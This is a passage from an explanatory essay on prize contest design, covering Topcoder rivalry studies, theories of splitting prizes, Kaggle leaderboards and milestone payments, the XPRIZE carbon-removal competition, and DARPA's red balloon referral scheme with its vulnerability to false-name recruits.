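So five more rivals would lower the best score by about 27 points on a predictable problem and raise it by about 11 on an unpredictable one. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant. The gain of 2.2 points per extra rival on unpredictable problems is less certain, because its margin of error, estimated roughly from the published standard errors, is nearly four points either way. The evidence that extra rivals hurt on predictable problems is stronger than the evidence that they help on unpredictable ones.

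Boudreau and colleagues expected parallel search to matter more on unpredictable problems, but they also found that rivals discouraged coders less on these problems, probably because it is harder to tell who will win. The top-rated coder in a room won about 7 per cent less often for each additional area a problem covered, but this estimate is not statistically significant.

These are also small puzzles designed to be solvable in 75 minutes. Coders could vary how hard they concentrated, but not how many days or how much money they spent. Real research problems are often much less predictable than a Topcoder problem with three tags, so parallel search should matter more in research than it did here.

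### Most coders slacken, the best don't

In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) followed individual coders to find out who responds to extra rivals. Their data cover 2,775 people, many of whom competed repeatedly, in 755 rooms with cash prizes from 2005 to 2007. All the rooms were in the upper of Topcoder's two divisions and date from after random assignment began. The researchers estimated the expected score for each rating and room size without assuming a particular shape for the relationship, then compared rooms of 17 with rooms of 19.

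The two extra rivals had no detectable effect on the lowest-rated coders, who had little chance of winning anyway. Coders in the middle did worse. Their loss grew with rating up to a point and then shrank, and the highest-rated coders did better with the extra rivals. Over 95 per cent of the observations lie below the rating at which the effect turns positive.

The theory predicts this pattern. A middling coder competes against many people of similar ability, and one more rival removes what little they could expect to gain. A star usually wins comfortably and can work a bit harder to stay ahead of a larger field. The pattern also fits the 2011 finding that scores at the 90th percentile fell the most, since a coder at that level is strong but probably not quite strong enough to gain from a larger field.

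Performance also depends on who the rivals are. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025) covers 16,846 coders who met opponents at random in programming contests. On average, they performed better against opponents they had a history of rivalry with, but skilled coders benefited more and less skilled ones did worse.

### Redesigning the contests on a computer

Boudreau and colleagues also fitted an all-pay model with several prizes to the same data. The model explained the scores almost exactly as well as their estimate without a model, so they used it to simulate rules that Topcoder hadn't tried.

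| Simulated change | Effect on the average score | Effect on the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms of 25 instead of 14, same prizes per room | −41 | +386 |
| Rooms of 25 instead of 14, with prizes raised in proportion to room size | +113 | +1,096 |
| Upper of two divisions gets seven times the prize money of the lower, instead of the same: upper division | +121 | +1,226 |
| The same change: lower division | −73 | −330 |

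If prizes per room stay the same, bigger rooms cut prize spending by 44 per cent, because the same number of coders fill only 14 rooms for every 25 they filled before. Shifting money to the upper division costs nothing extra, whereas getting the same 1,226 points by raising prizes alone would take over 66 per cent more money.

There are reasons to be cautious about the simulated gains in the highest score. The 386-point change works out at about 35 points per rival, while the 2011 study found that the best score in a room barely changed. The simulated figure seems to describe a coder at the very top of the 0-to-1 rating scale, and few rooms contain one, since the average rating is 0.20. Rooms of 25 are also outside the range of the data.

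The direction is plausible, though, and the simple all-pay model shows why. Suppose 400 contestants with evenly spread abilities compete for prize money of 1. With a single prize, their total effort averages 0.995 and the best entry 0.499. If the sponsor splits them into 20 rooms with a prize of 1/20 each, total effort falls only to 0.905, but the best entry falls to 0.045, because the most able person is now competing for a twentieth of the money. Rooms suit a company that wants hundreds of programmers to come back every week, but they would be a poor way to buy one excellent program.

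Topcoder also separates strong coders from weak ones. In the simulations, going from one division to four raises the scores of people near the top of each new division, by as much as 1,500 points in the highest division. It lowers the scores of people near the bottom of each, who no longer have anyone close behind them. Sponsors often justify such divisions by saying that unequal rivals discourage each other. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) find no robust theoretical basis for that claim in single-round contests, because inequality raises total effort in some standard models and lowers it in others. The case for divisions therefore has to rest on data from the contest in question.

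### One prize or several

Galton concluded that the first prize should be three times the second, but he did not say what the organizer was trying to achieve. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, considered an organizer who wants the most total effort from contestants who know their own ability but not their rivals'. The best division of prizes depends on how the cost of an entry rises with its quality. Costs are linear if each extra unit of quality costs the same as the one before, concave if it costs less, and convex if it costs more. With linear or concave costs, a single prize is best, however ability is distributed.

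Suppose three rivals have linear costs and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the Taskcn section. With a single prize of 1, a contestant of ability v submits an entry of quality 2v³/3. The average quality is 1/6, so total effort is 1/2.

Now split the money into two prizes of 1/2. A contestant gets one by not finishing last, which happens with probability 1 − (1−v)², so the expected prize is v − v²/2. A contestant who imitates a slightly higher ability increases the expected prize at the rate 1 − v, and in equilibrium the quality of the entry rises at v times that rate:

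b′(v) = v(1−v), and therefore b(v) = v²/2 − v³/3.

This averages 1/12, so total effort is 1/4, half of what one prize produced. The best entry falls even further, from 0.33 to 0.13.

But contestants with ability v below 0.5 submit better entries when the prize is split, and at v = 0.5 the two rules give the same quality. Under the split prize, a contestant of ability 0.3 submits an entry of quality 0.036 instead of 0.018, while one of ability 0.9 submits 0.16 instead of 0.49. A second prize gives weaker contestants something they can hope to win, but it also reduces what the strongest lose by coming second. In this example the two effects cancel exactly, so total effort is half of the first prize, whatever the size of the second.

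### When extra quality gets more expensive

If costs are convex, the first units of quality are cheap, so a little encouragement gets a lot out of weak contestants, and holding back costs the strong ones less quality than it did before. Moldovanu and Sela give a test for whether this makes a second prize worthwhile. For evenly spread abilities and an entry that costs q^β/v, the test becomes simple. Moving some money to a second prize raises total effort if

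β > n/(n−2).

With three rivals, costs would have to rise faster than the cube of quality. With four, they would have to rise faster than the square, and with ten, an exponent above 1.25 would be enough.

Similar abilities also favour a second prize. In an example from Moldovanu and Sela, three contestants have quadratic costs, and the least able contestant's cost for a given entry is at most twice the most able's. The best split of the prize money is about 63 per cent for first place and 37 per cent for second. In this example, a single prize does worse even with an entry fee that keeps out weaker contestants.

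Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) prove in *Turning Up the Heat* that when equally able contestants have convex costs, making the prizes more unequal always lowers effort, and so does adding contestants. Equal rivals in an all-pay auction expect to gain nothing, so each one's average cost equals an equal share of the prize money, however the sponsor divides it. Unequal prizes make each contestant's effort vary more, from almost none to an all-out attempt at the top prize. With convex costs, varying effort produces less quality than steady effort at the same average cost. Effort is highest when everyone except the last-placed contestant gets the same prize.

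| Three rivals, prize money of 1 | Total effort, one prize | Total effort, two equal prizes | Best entry, one prize | Best entry, two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private abilities, linear costs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Private abilities, quadratic costs | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Equal abilities, linear costs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Equal abilities, quadratic costs | 1.50 | 1.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

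Effort here means the quality it produces. Splitting the prize raises total effort only in the last row and makes the best entry worse in all four rows. Fang and colleagues assume that all contestants know one another's ability, which Baranski and Goel (2024) call quite restrictive. Topcoder's coders can see one another's ratings, so they come closer to meeting that assumption than most contestants do, but their abilities are far from equal.

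### Large fields, gambles and mixed aims

*Performance-maximizing large contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2020) studies contests with many unequal entrants. If effort costs are convex, or if entrants are risk-averse because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before, the sponsor gets the most total effort by offering many different prizes that shrink gradually with rank. How far down the ranking the prizes should go depends on which condition holds. Only the top half should get anything if costs are linear and entrants are risk-averse with evenly spread ability, while nearly everyone should get at least a little if costs are quadratic.

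For quadratic costs, evenly spread ability and entrants who don't mind risk, Olszewski and Siegel's formula gives a contestant who beats a fraction z of the field 4z³ times the average prize money per contestant. In a contest of 100 people with $10,000 to give away, the winner would get about $400, someone who beats 90 per cent of the others $292 and someone in the middle $50. Total effort would be roughly three times what a single $10,000 prize would draw, but the best entry would be only about a quarter as good, because the most able contestant would be working for $400. This split suits a sales contest but not a sponsor who needs one answer. Olszewski and Siegel say an organizer who cares only about the top group, as a mathematical olympiad might, should spend the whole budget on that group.

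Contestants may also be able to choose how much risk to take, for example by trying an unproven method instead of a safe one. In Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), *Choosing Your Own Luck*, several equal rivals each pick an effort and can add any gamble that leaves their average result unchanged. A single prize then draws at least as much effort as any other division, whatever the shape of the costs, because contestants can pursue a big prize by working steadily and gambling with the result. They no longer have to vary their effort, which would raise their expected costs if costs are convex. With convex costs throughout, effort is the same under every division. In the last row of the table above, total effort would be 1.22 with one prize or two, less than either figure without gambling. The assumption that any fair gamble is available seems too generous for a 75-minute programming test and more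 reasonable for architecture or research.

Many sponsors want both a good winner and a good field. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) studies a website that rewards content creators by showing their work to users. The site cares about the quality of what users see and the average quality of everything on offer. Suppose the creators are identical and an item of quality q costs q^β to make. If the site cares only about what users see, it should show only the best item, whatever β is. If it cares only about average quality, it should show only the best item when β is below 1, and show all but the last-ranked item equally when β is above 1. At β = 1, any division of exposure that gives the last-ranked item none works equally well.

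For a mixture of the two aims, and for many other objectives, the best rule gives the most to first place, nothing to last place, and the same amount to everyone in between. The sponsor then has to choose only the size of the first prize. Olszewski and Siegel recommend a gradual scale instead because their contestants differ in ability. As those differences shrink, the best prizes in their model also become more equal.

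However, a sponsor decides only how to divide the money, and contestants may care about other rewards too. Topcoder pays cash to the top two coders in a room, and only in some of its contests. Boudreau and colleagues used their fitted model to estimate what each place was worth to the coders, and found significant value in fifth and tenth place as well as the top two. About 138 points of the average score of 271 did not depend on prizes. Employers such as Google and Microsoft look at the ratings, and members discuss changes in each other's ratings on the site's message boards. Each coder's reward therefore already falls gradually with rank before Topcoder adds any cash, so the best division of the cash could be more concentrated on the top places than the models recommend for the reward as a whole.

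## Kaggle: public rankings and prizes paid along the way

A Topcoder match lasts 75 minutes, so contestants have little time to react to their rivals' progress. Contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, usually run for about three months, and everyone can follow the scores from day to day. The sponsor of a long contest has to decide what to tell contestants while they are still working and whether to pay anyone before the end.

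In one Kaggle contest, entrants had to identify species of plankton from images. In such contests, the sponsor publishes training data with the right answers and test data without them. Contestants use the training data to build a program that predicts the answers, run it on the test data and submit the predictions. They can submit more than once, up to a daily limit.

Kaggle scores each entry automatically on two separate parts of the test data. The score on one part appears immediately on a public leaderboard. The score on the other part stays hidden until the contest closes, and it decides who wins. Contestants don't know which items belong to which part. If the public score decided the prize, a team could make hundreds of small changes, keep those that happened to raise its score, and end up with a program that works well only on the public items.

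*Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) uses data on 57 Kaggle contests from 2010 to 2016, before AI tools could write much of an entry. The average contest offered $30,489 in prizes and drew 894 teams, most of which had one member. Teams entered 16.5 times on average, and about a fifth of all entries arrived in the last tenth of the contest. The public and hidden scores had a correlation of 0.99, but the team at the top of the final public leaderboard won only 29 of the 57 contests, and one winner ranked 54th on that leaderboard.

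### Two reasons to hold back

*Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall 2023, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2025) describes two forces that discourage contestants in a long contest from making another attempt. The first is current competition, which means that a new attempt will probably not beat a top score that is already high. It is strongest near the end, when contestants have used up the easy improvements. The second is future competition, which means that even an attempt that takes the lead may lose it before the deadline. This force is strongest at the start, when most of the rivals' entries are still to come.

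A prize for whoever leads halfway through a contest weakens later competition, because the leader keeps the money even if someone overtakes them. It also leaves less money for the end and encourages early work, which raises the score everyone else has to beat.

Lemus and Marshall illustrate the trade-off with a contestant who can make one attempt in each of two periods. Each attempt costs c and produces a random score, and F(x) is the chance that the score is x or less. Under a single final prize of 1, the contestant wins if the better of the two scores exceeds b₂, which stands for what the rivals will have achieved by the end. An attempt is worthwhile if

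1 − F(b₂) > c.

Now suppose the sponsor pays v for a first-period score above a lower bar, b₁, and the remaining 1 − v at the end for beating b₂. A second attempt is then worthwhile only if

(1 − v)(1 − F(b₂)) > c,

which is harder to satisfy. The first attempt, however, has become more attractive. For a contestant who does not plan to try again, it is worthwhile if

1 − F(b₂) + v(F(b₂) − F(b₁)) > c.

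The extra term is the early prize multiplied by the chance of getting a score that would win at halfway but not at the end.

Suppose scores are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the bars are 0.5 and 0.9, and the early prize is 0.3. Under the single prize, each attempt is worth 0.10. Under the split prize, the first attempt on its own is worth 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22, and the second is worth 0.07.

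| Cost of an attempt | Single final prize | Split prize |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | Tries, and tries again if the first score is 0.9 or less | The same |
| 0.07 to 0.10 | Tries, and tries again if the first score is 0.9 or less | Tries once |
| 0.10 to 0.22 | Doesn't try | Tries once |
| Above 0.22 | Doesn't try | Doesn't try |

In the second row, splitting the prize cuts the chance of a score above 0.9 from 19 per cent to 10 per cent. In the third row, it raises that chance from zero to 10 per cent. An early prize therefore helps when contestants would not start without it, and does harm when they would have kept going anyway. In a real contest the bars also depend on what rivals do, so it takes data to find out which effect is larger.

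### What a leaderboard does

A leaderboard avoids the copying that Taskcn's open entries allowed, but it can still discourage people. When an entry on Kaggle raised the top score noticeably, the number of new entries fell by about 2 per cent on average. Teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5 per cent more entries, while the others submitted about 4 per cent fewer. This resembles the Topcoder finding that extra rivals led most coders to make less effort and the best ones to make more. But teams reach the top ten partly by persisting, which may explain some of the difference.

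Every Kaggle contest has a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall could not compare real contests with and without one. Instead, they built a model in which strong and weak teams arrive at random times and decide after each entry whether to make another or quit for good. They estimated the cost of an entry in each contest from the teams' actual decisions, then simulated the same contests with each team seeing only its own scores.

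The leaderboard increased the number of entries by 21 per cent and the top score by 1.7 per cent. The extra entries came from strong teams. Without a leaderboard, a strong team has to decide for itself what score is good enough, and it may stop there without knowing that it is behind. The leaderboard helped most when entries took a lot of work relative to the prize, and when strong teams' scores varied a lot, so that the lead changed often. It made the top score worse in about a fifth of the contests.

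Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment with 220 students at the University of Illinois. They divided the students into 44 contests of five, each lasting ten days, with a $50 gift card for the most accurate solution to a simple prediction problem. Half the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. These drew about 39 entries each, compared with about 8 in the others, and their best scores were better by 30 per cent of the average.

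The effect on entries has the same direction in the experiment and the model, but it is many times larger in the experiment. One possible reason is that the contests without a leaderboard gave students no feedback, while the simulated teams could still see their own scores. A student who can't tell whether the last entry improved on the one before has little reason to send another. The experiment may therefore overstate what a sponsor loses by hiding only the rivals' scores.

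In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) designed a laboratory game in which players competed by bidding money, so they had nothing to learn about their own performance. In this all-pay auction, two players bid over two stages, and the higher total won a prize of 20 dirhams. Between the stages, each player learned the other's exact bid, whether it was at least 5, whether it was at least 10, or only who was ahead, depending on the rule.

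In theory, total bids average the value of the prize under every rule, as they do with a single round of bidding. The 180 students bid 7 to 9 per cent more than that, with no detectable difference between the rules. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to bid nothing in the second stage, as the discouragement effect predicts, while leaders did not ease off in the same way. All four rules gave players some information, so the experiment does not compare feedback with no feedback. Goel and colleagues also note that Lemus and Marshall's experiment and another by Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha found contrasting results on leaderboards. The case for a leaderboard is probably strongest where the scores also help contestants improve their work, as on Kaggle.

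### Paying before the deadline

To study early prizes, Lemus and Marshall fitted a second model to the ten best teams in each of the 57 contests. In this model, teams get chances to enter at random moments. Each entry either raises the top score by a small step or leaves it unchanged, and raising it becomes harder as the score climbs. They compared a single prize for the final leader with six other ways of paying out the same money, and looked for the best version of each.

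The table shows the average change relative to a single final prize. "Tailored" means the sponsor chooses the amounts, dates and target scores separately for each contest, and "uniform" means it uses the same ones for all 57.

| Payment rule | Entries, tailored | Top score, tailored (standard deviations) | Entries, uniform | Top score, uniform (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally spaced payments to the leader | +13% | +0.017 | +13% | +0.016 |
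| Four equally spaced payments | +25% | +0.032 | +25% | +0.032 |
| Six equally spaced payments | +31% | +0.039 | +30% | +0.039 |
| Two payments, the first at the best moment | +21% | +0.030 | +15% | +0.020 |
| Everything to the first team to reach a target score | +31% | +0.040 | −85% | −0.168 |
| Part for reaching a target score, the rest to the final leader | +37% | +0.047 | +8% | +0.010 |

The last rule, a milestone prize combined with a final prize, did best in 82 per cent of contests when the sponsor could tailor it. But a sponsor rarely knows in advance how hard the problem will be, and a sensible target for one contest may be out of reach or trivial in another. Payments to the interim leader are much safer because they need no target. The best six-payment scheme for use across all contests pays out 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 25 per cent of the money at equal intervals, and it does almost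 as well as one tailored to each contest.

A more complicated rule could do better than these simple ones. The best possible rule is too hard to compute for a full-length contest, but Lemus and Marshall worked it out for short ones. In those, a single milestone prize plus a final prize achieved between 68 and 96 per cent of the best rule's gain.

They also calculated that a sponsor using the best simple rule could match the results of the single final prize with 52 per cent of the budget. The average saving was $14,894 with the tailored milestone rule and $14,355 with the uniform six payments. These savings are weaker evidence for the power of early prizes than they seem, because under the milestone rule, nearly doubling the budget from that level improves the top score by only about 0.047 standard deviations. The result mainly suggests that the best scores on Kaggle do not depend much on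 prize money.

The model also treats the number of teams as fixed. A sponsor who halved the prize might attract fewer teams, as requesters on Taskcn did when they offered less, and might lose some good ones. The saving is therefore likely to be smaller than in the model.

### The student trial

Lemus and Marshall then tested two of the rules on 405 students from the University of British Columbia and the University of Illinois. They formed 81 contests of five students, each lasting 11 days and paying $100 in gift cards, and assigned 27 at random to each of three rules:

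- The final leader received $100.
- The leader at the end of day 9 received $30 and the final leader $70.
- The first student to reach a target received $30 and the final leader $70.

The task was again to predict the values of a function, and the student with the smallest error won. The milestone prize reduced the best error by 0.054, about a third of the average of 0.174. The reduction was statistically significant and larger than the model had predicted.

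The prize for the interim leader had no detectable effect, but the trial was too small to show whether such a prize helps. The average best error was 0.026 higher than with a single prize, give or take about 0.12. Without one unusual contest, the average was lower than with a single prize.

When there was a payment on day 9, students sent more entries before it, with the largest difference on day 8, and fewer in the last three days. When there was a target, the extra entries came mostly in the first four days. But the total number of entries did not differ detectably between the three rules. In the model, the top score rises because there are more entries, so the trial is better evidence for the milestone rule than for the model's explanation of why it works. Students may have done better because they started earlier, but the trial can't confirm that.

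The researchers set the target at the median winning score from an earlier experiment with the same problem, an advantage few sponsors have. Without that score, they would have faced the difficulty that makes uniform milestones fail in the simulations.

Other laboratory evidence favours a single prize. Lemus and Marshall cite Klein and Schmutzler's study of a two-stage contest, in which one final prize worked better than paying part of the money earlier, both in theory and in the laboratory. In the laboratory, the single prize increased effort by 41 per cent.

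### A hundred million dollars in stages

A Kaggle contestant needs little more than a computer, but teams that have to build equipment may need money before they can finish, which gives a sponsor another reason to pay early. In 2021 XPRIZE launched a $100 million competition, funded by the Musk Foundation, for ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air and oceans. It planned to pay up to 15 teams $1 million each after a year and keep most of the money for the end.

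The contest drew more than 1,300 teams. XPRIZE (2025) reports that it paid $15 million in milestone awards for early demonstrations and $5 million to student teams. In May 2024 it selected 20 finalists, who had a year to show that they could remove about 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and make a credible case for doing so on a vastly larger scale. Mati Carbon won the $50 million grand prize in April 2025. It spreads crushed basalt on farmland in India, and the rock takes up carbon dioxide as it weathers. NetZero, Vaulted Deep and UNDO Carbon received $15 million, $8 million and $5 million. Two other teams, which came closest to meeting the requirements in the air and ocean categories, received $1 million each.

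XPRIZE estimates that half the teams formed in order to compete, and Scientific American reports that Mati was one of them. This is reasonable evidence that the contest drew people into the field, though the estimate comes from the organizer. It is hard to say how much the prize achieved, and harder to say how much the early payments did, because a team could reasonably have started work without either. In 2022 a group of technology companies promised to buy $925 million worth of carbon removal by the end of the decade, and the United States increased its subsidies for capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

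### When nobody knows whether it can be done

Kaggle contestants can usually expect that a slightly better score is possible. But a sponsor sometimes asks for something that may be impossible, and contestants who watch one another fail become pessimistic. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) ask how a sponsor who needs only one success should deal with this.

Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100, and each can make one attempt in each of two periods. The goal is equally likely to be possible or impossible. Each attempt costs 9 and, if the goal is possible, has a 50% chance of success.

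Under the obvious design, where the organiser announces every success immediately and gives the whole prize to whoever succeeds first, both contestants try in the first period and give up if neither succeeds. Each then knows that two attempts have failed, which lowers the chance that the goal is possible from 50 to 20 per cent. Another attempt by either contestant would succeed with probability 0.1. A success would earn 75 on average, because half the time the rival would succeed in the same period and share the prize. The attempt is therefore worth 7.5, which is less than its cost.

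Now suppose the sponsor keeps all results secret until the end and divides the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded by then. A contestant who fails in the first period knows only about that failure, and puts the chance that the goal is possible at a third. Another attempt therefore has a 1/6 chance of success. If it succeeds, the goal must be possible, so there is a 75 per cent chance that the rival also succeeds by the end. The contestant's average share is 62.5, which makes the attempt worth 10.4. Both keep going, and the sponsor's chance of a success rises from 37.5 to 47 per cent. It cannot exceed 50 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the goal is impossible.

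The sponsor has to change both rules. If the sponsor keeps results secret but still gives the whole prize to the first success, the second attempt is worth 6.25, because that attempt earns nothing if the rival has already succeeded. If the sponsor shares the prize but announces successes, two failures are again public knowledge and the second attempt is worth 7.5.

Halac and colleagues prove that giving the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed is best when successes are announced immediately, and that splitting it equally among those who succeed is best when successes are kept secret. If the goal is certainly possible, immediate announcement and a single winner are best overall. In an article from Columbia Business School, Halac describes a mixed design that announces any success and gives the winner the whole prize until a fixed date, then keeps successes secret and shares the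 prize. The less likely success is, the earlier the switch should come.

### Netflix's final countdown

Many sponsors want more than one success. Instead of the algorithm that won its million-dollar contest, Netflix used a combination of two less accurate ones, which took less engineering work. In *Optimal Feedback in Contests* (2022), Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues consider a sponsor who wants as much work as possible for a fixed prize, on a goal that is certainly achievable. Each contestant can succeed once, and the sponsor can observe successes but not effort.

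Suppose a month's work costs a contestant 40, and someone who keeps working succeeds after a month on average. Contestants are willing to work as long as a success earns them at least 40 on average. If the sponsor pays 100 for the first success, the contest ends after an average of one month's work in total, which costs the contestants 40. They keep the other 60, which the sponsor could have used to buy more effort.

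A prize of 100 is enough to pay for two and a half successes at 40 each. The sponsor should therefore wait for two successes and then announce a final countdown, just long enough to give a third success a 50% chance. With ten contestants, that is under three days. If someone succeeds during the countdown, the contest ends, that contestant receives 40, and the first two receive 30 each. Otherwise the first two receive 50 each, so they also average 40. The contestants do two and a half months' work in total, on average, which is as much as the prize can pay for.

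Ely and colleagues call this a second-chance contest and prove that no other kind draws the maximum effort as quickly. The sponsor has to tell contestants as soon as they succeed. Otherwise, those who have worked for a while begin to suspect they have already succeeded and will continue only for a larger reward.

The Netflix contest also gave rivals 30 days to respond once a team first achieved the required 10 per cent improvement, so they had a reason to keep working. The theory goes further and gives a latecomer more than those who succeeded earlier, which might be hard to defend to the earlier contestants.

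### A raffle that favours early success

The second-chance design assumes that there are enough contestants to compete away all the profit from the prize, and that the chance of success does not fall as people work. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) instead models a contest with few contestants, in which each month of work may be less likely to produce a success than the month before.

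The best design is then for the sponsor to tell contestants nothing until a set date, not even whether their own work has succeeded, so everyone keeps working. After that date, the sponsor tells contestants as soon as they succeed. Those who have succeeded stop, and the rest continue until a final deadline.

At the end, the sponsor raffles the prize among those who succeeded. An early success earns one ticket and a late success earns a fraction of a ticket. If a late success earns half a ticket, and one contestant succeeds early and two late, the early one wins with probability 1/2 and each late one with probability 1/4.

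The sponsor uses silence early because effort is cheapest to buy then. A larger reward for late success tempts people to put off their work, so the sponsor would have to raise the reward for early success as well. The early ticket also has to be worth more because contestants in the silent phase know they may keep working after they have already succeeded, and they need compensation for that.

Lemus and Marshall's payment schemes, by contrast, pay most of the money at the end. The main reason is that a Kaggle leader can lose the lead, whereas a success in Ely and colleagues' model is permanent. Money paid early may reward a score that someone beats a week later, and it can't then be used to keep teams working in the final weeks. A raffle would also be a strange choice for a sponsor who can measure exactly whose predictions are best. It makes more sense when the sponsor can see only whether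 someone has succeeded. Ely and colleagues give the example of a professional firm choosing which associate to promote to partner. Success before a certain date counts for more, but the choice also depends on things the associates can't predict, such as which department needs a partner that year, so to them it looks much like a draw.

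## DARPA's red balloons: paying people to recruit others

On 5 December 2009, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, moored ten red weather balloons in parks across the United States. It offered $40,000 to the first person or team to report where all ten were. DARPA had announced the Network Challenge five weeks earlier but kept the sites secret. A senior intelligence analyst had called the task "impossible" by conventional methods. According to DARPA (2011), the organisers were prepared for the search to last several days. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) finished in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

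Sponsors on Taskcn and Kaggle set a deadline and pay for the best entry they have by then. DARPA instead set the result it wanted and let the time vary. A sponsor that sets a deadline has to judge how long the work will take and needs a way to rank unequal entries. Setting a target requires knowing which result is worth the money and, as with milestone prizes on Kaggle, how hard it will be to reach. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a desert route, but no vehicle did.

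A fixed target suited the balloon contest because DARPA could check an answer at once, no result could be better than finding all ten, and DARPA wanted to learn how fast people could organise. But the prize was all or nothing, so a team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute that found nine balloons won no money. This rule also led teams to swap sightings. DARPA (2010) describes how George Hotz, a hacker with almost 50,000 Twitter followers, announced his search an hour before the start and located eight balloons, four from his followers and four through trades.

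### Why tell anyone else?

No team could watch the whole country, so teams had to recruit. Paying only the person who finds a balloon doesn't help much, because anyone who passes on the news gains a rival. If three people are equally likely to find a balloon worth $2,000, each can expect $667. Telling a fourth person cuts that to $500. Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011), in *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons*, point to the same conflict in raffles, where the organiser wants to sell more tickets but people who already have tickets don't want more sold.

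The MIT team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. People who signed up could invite others through a link, so the team knew who had recruited whom. When someone found a balloon, the money went back along the chain of invitations:

- The finder received $2,000.
- Whoever had invited the finder received $1,000.
- Whoever had invited that person received $500.
- Each earlier person in the chain received half as much as the one they had invited, back to someone who had signed up without an invitation.

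For a chain of r people, the payments total 4,000 × (1 − 1/2^r) dollars. That is $3,500 for three people and $3,996 for ten, and the total is always below $4,000. MIT could therefore make the offer without knowing how far it would spread. The finder also gets the same amount however long the chain is, so someone who hears from a friend gains nothing by ignoring the friend's link and signing up directly.

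In *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, which describes the MIT team's method, Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010) consider two extremes to examine whether the referral money makes up for the extra rival. If everybody searches a different area, a new recruit takes nothing from anyone, so inviting people always pays. At the other extreme, the group is certain to find the balloon and each member is equally likely to be the finder, so a recruit only lowers everyone else's chances.

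In this pessimistic case, suppose there are three people, two of whom can each invite one friend. If neither does, each expects $667. If only one does, four people search, and the inviter expects a quarter of $2,000 plus a quarter of $1,000, which is $750, while the other expects $500. If both do, each expects $600. Inviting is therefore the better choice whatever the other person does, even though both would earn more if neither did. This prisoner's dilemma helps the team, because five people search instead of three.

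Pickard and colleagues prove that in the pessimistic case it is an equilibrium for everyone to invite all their friends, as long as no one's direct and indirect recruits make up more than half of the participants. Someone with more recruits than that would be competing mainly with them, and might do better not to invite anyone.

### How far the offer spread

The team signed up almost 4,400 people in the 36 hours or so before the contest started, according to Pickard and colleagues, though DARPA puts the number at almost 5,400. The recruits formed 845 trees of invitations. The largest tree had 602 people, and the deepest had 14 levels.

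On average, each person recruited 0.80 others. Because that figure is below 1, recruitment would have died out if new people had not kept signing up on their own. The average recruitment tree had only about five members. The result was still better than that of an experiment Pickard and colleagues cite, which rewarded newsletter subscribers for recommending the newsletter. Those who passed it on brought in 0.26 new subscribers each, and the largest of 7,188 chains reached 146 people in three months.

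It is harder to say how much of this was due to the payment rule, because there was no comparison group and a newsletter has less appeal than a one-day treasure hunt on national television. DARPA officers interviewed 53 competitors and saw little decisive advantage in either leading team's strategy. They thought MIT and Georgia Tech stood out mainly for their media coverage. Georgia Tech's team had promised its winnings to the Red Cross. Another team, Spot Big Red, promised money for sightings and confirmations but got no press and reported one balloon. The MIT rule probably helped build a large network quickly, but the team might not have won without the publicity.

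*Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019), which applied the rule to a contest for new ideas, suggests another advantage, which is that people will pass the news to distant acquaintances who have no ideas to submit but may know someone who does.

### Inventing a recruit

Suppose Ann invites Bob, and Bob finds a balloon. Bob should get $2,000 and Ann $1,000. But Bob can first use his own link to sign up an invented friend, and then report the balloon in the friend's name. He then collects the friend's $2,000 plus $1,000 for recruiting the friend, and Ann gets only $500. Half of Bob's $1,000 gain comes from Ann and half from money that MIT would have kept. With two invented friends he would collect $3,500, and with enough of them almost the whole $4,000.

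Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case in their data, possibly because the contest ended before people spotted the opportunity. A permanent referral scheme would give people more time to spot it.

*Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) gives an exact test for whether a rule is safe. Write x(j, n) for the payment to the j-th person in a chain of n. False names bring no gain if and only if, for every position and chain length,

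x(j, n) ≥ x(j, n+1) + x(j+1, n+1).

One place in a chain must pay at least as much as the combined payment for the two neighbouring places that the same person could occupy by adding a false name. MIT's rule fails this condition because a finder would receive $2,000 for one place but $3,000 ($1,000 + $2,000) for two.

Small adjustments can't fix this. If the finder's reward is the same for every chain length and the inviter gets anything at all, finders can invite themselves under a false name and collect the inviter's fee on top of their full reward. MIT's fixed reward for finders keeps people from bypassing their recruiters, but it also makes false names profitable.

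A rule can pass the test by paying everyone in a chain of n people 4,000/2^n dollars, so that each false name halves every payment. But a finder at the end of a chain of five gets $125, and would earn much more by signing up directly.

### A scheme that resists false names

Babaioff and colleagues let the finder's reward fall as the chain gets longer, but only by as much as a false name would bring in. The sponsor chooses a basic prize P, a fee b for each recruiter and a maximum chain length H. In a chain of h people, each recruiter gets b and the finder gets

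P + b × (H − h + 1).

If the chain is longer than H, nobody gets anything.

With P = $2,000, b = $400 and H = 5, a finder in a chain of three gets $3,200 and the two recruiters get $400 each, for a total of $4,000. If the finder adds a false name, the chain grows to four and the finder's reward drops to $2,800. The finder also collects $400 under the false name, so still ends up with $3,200.

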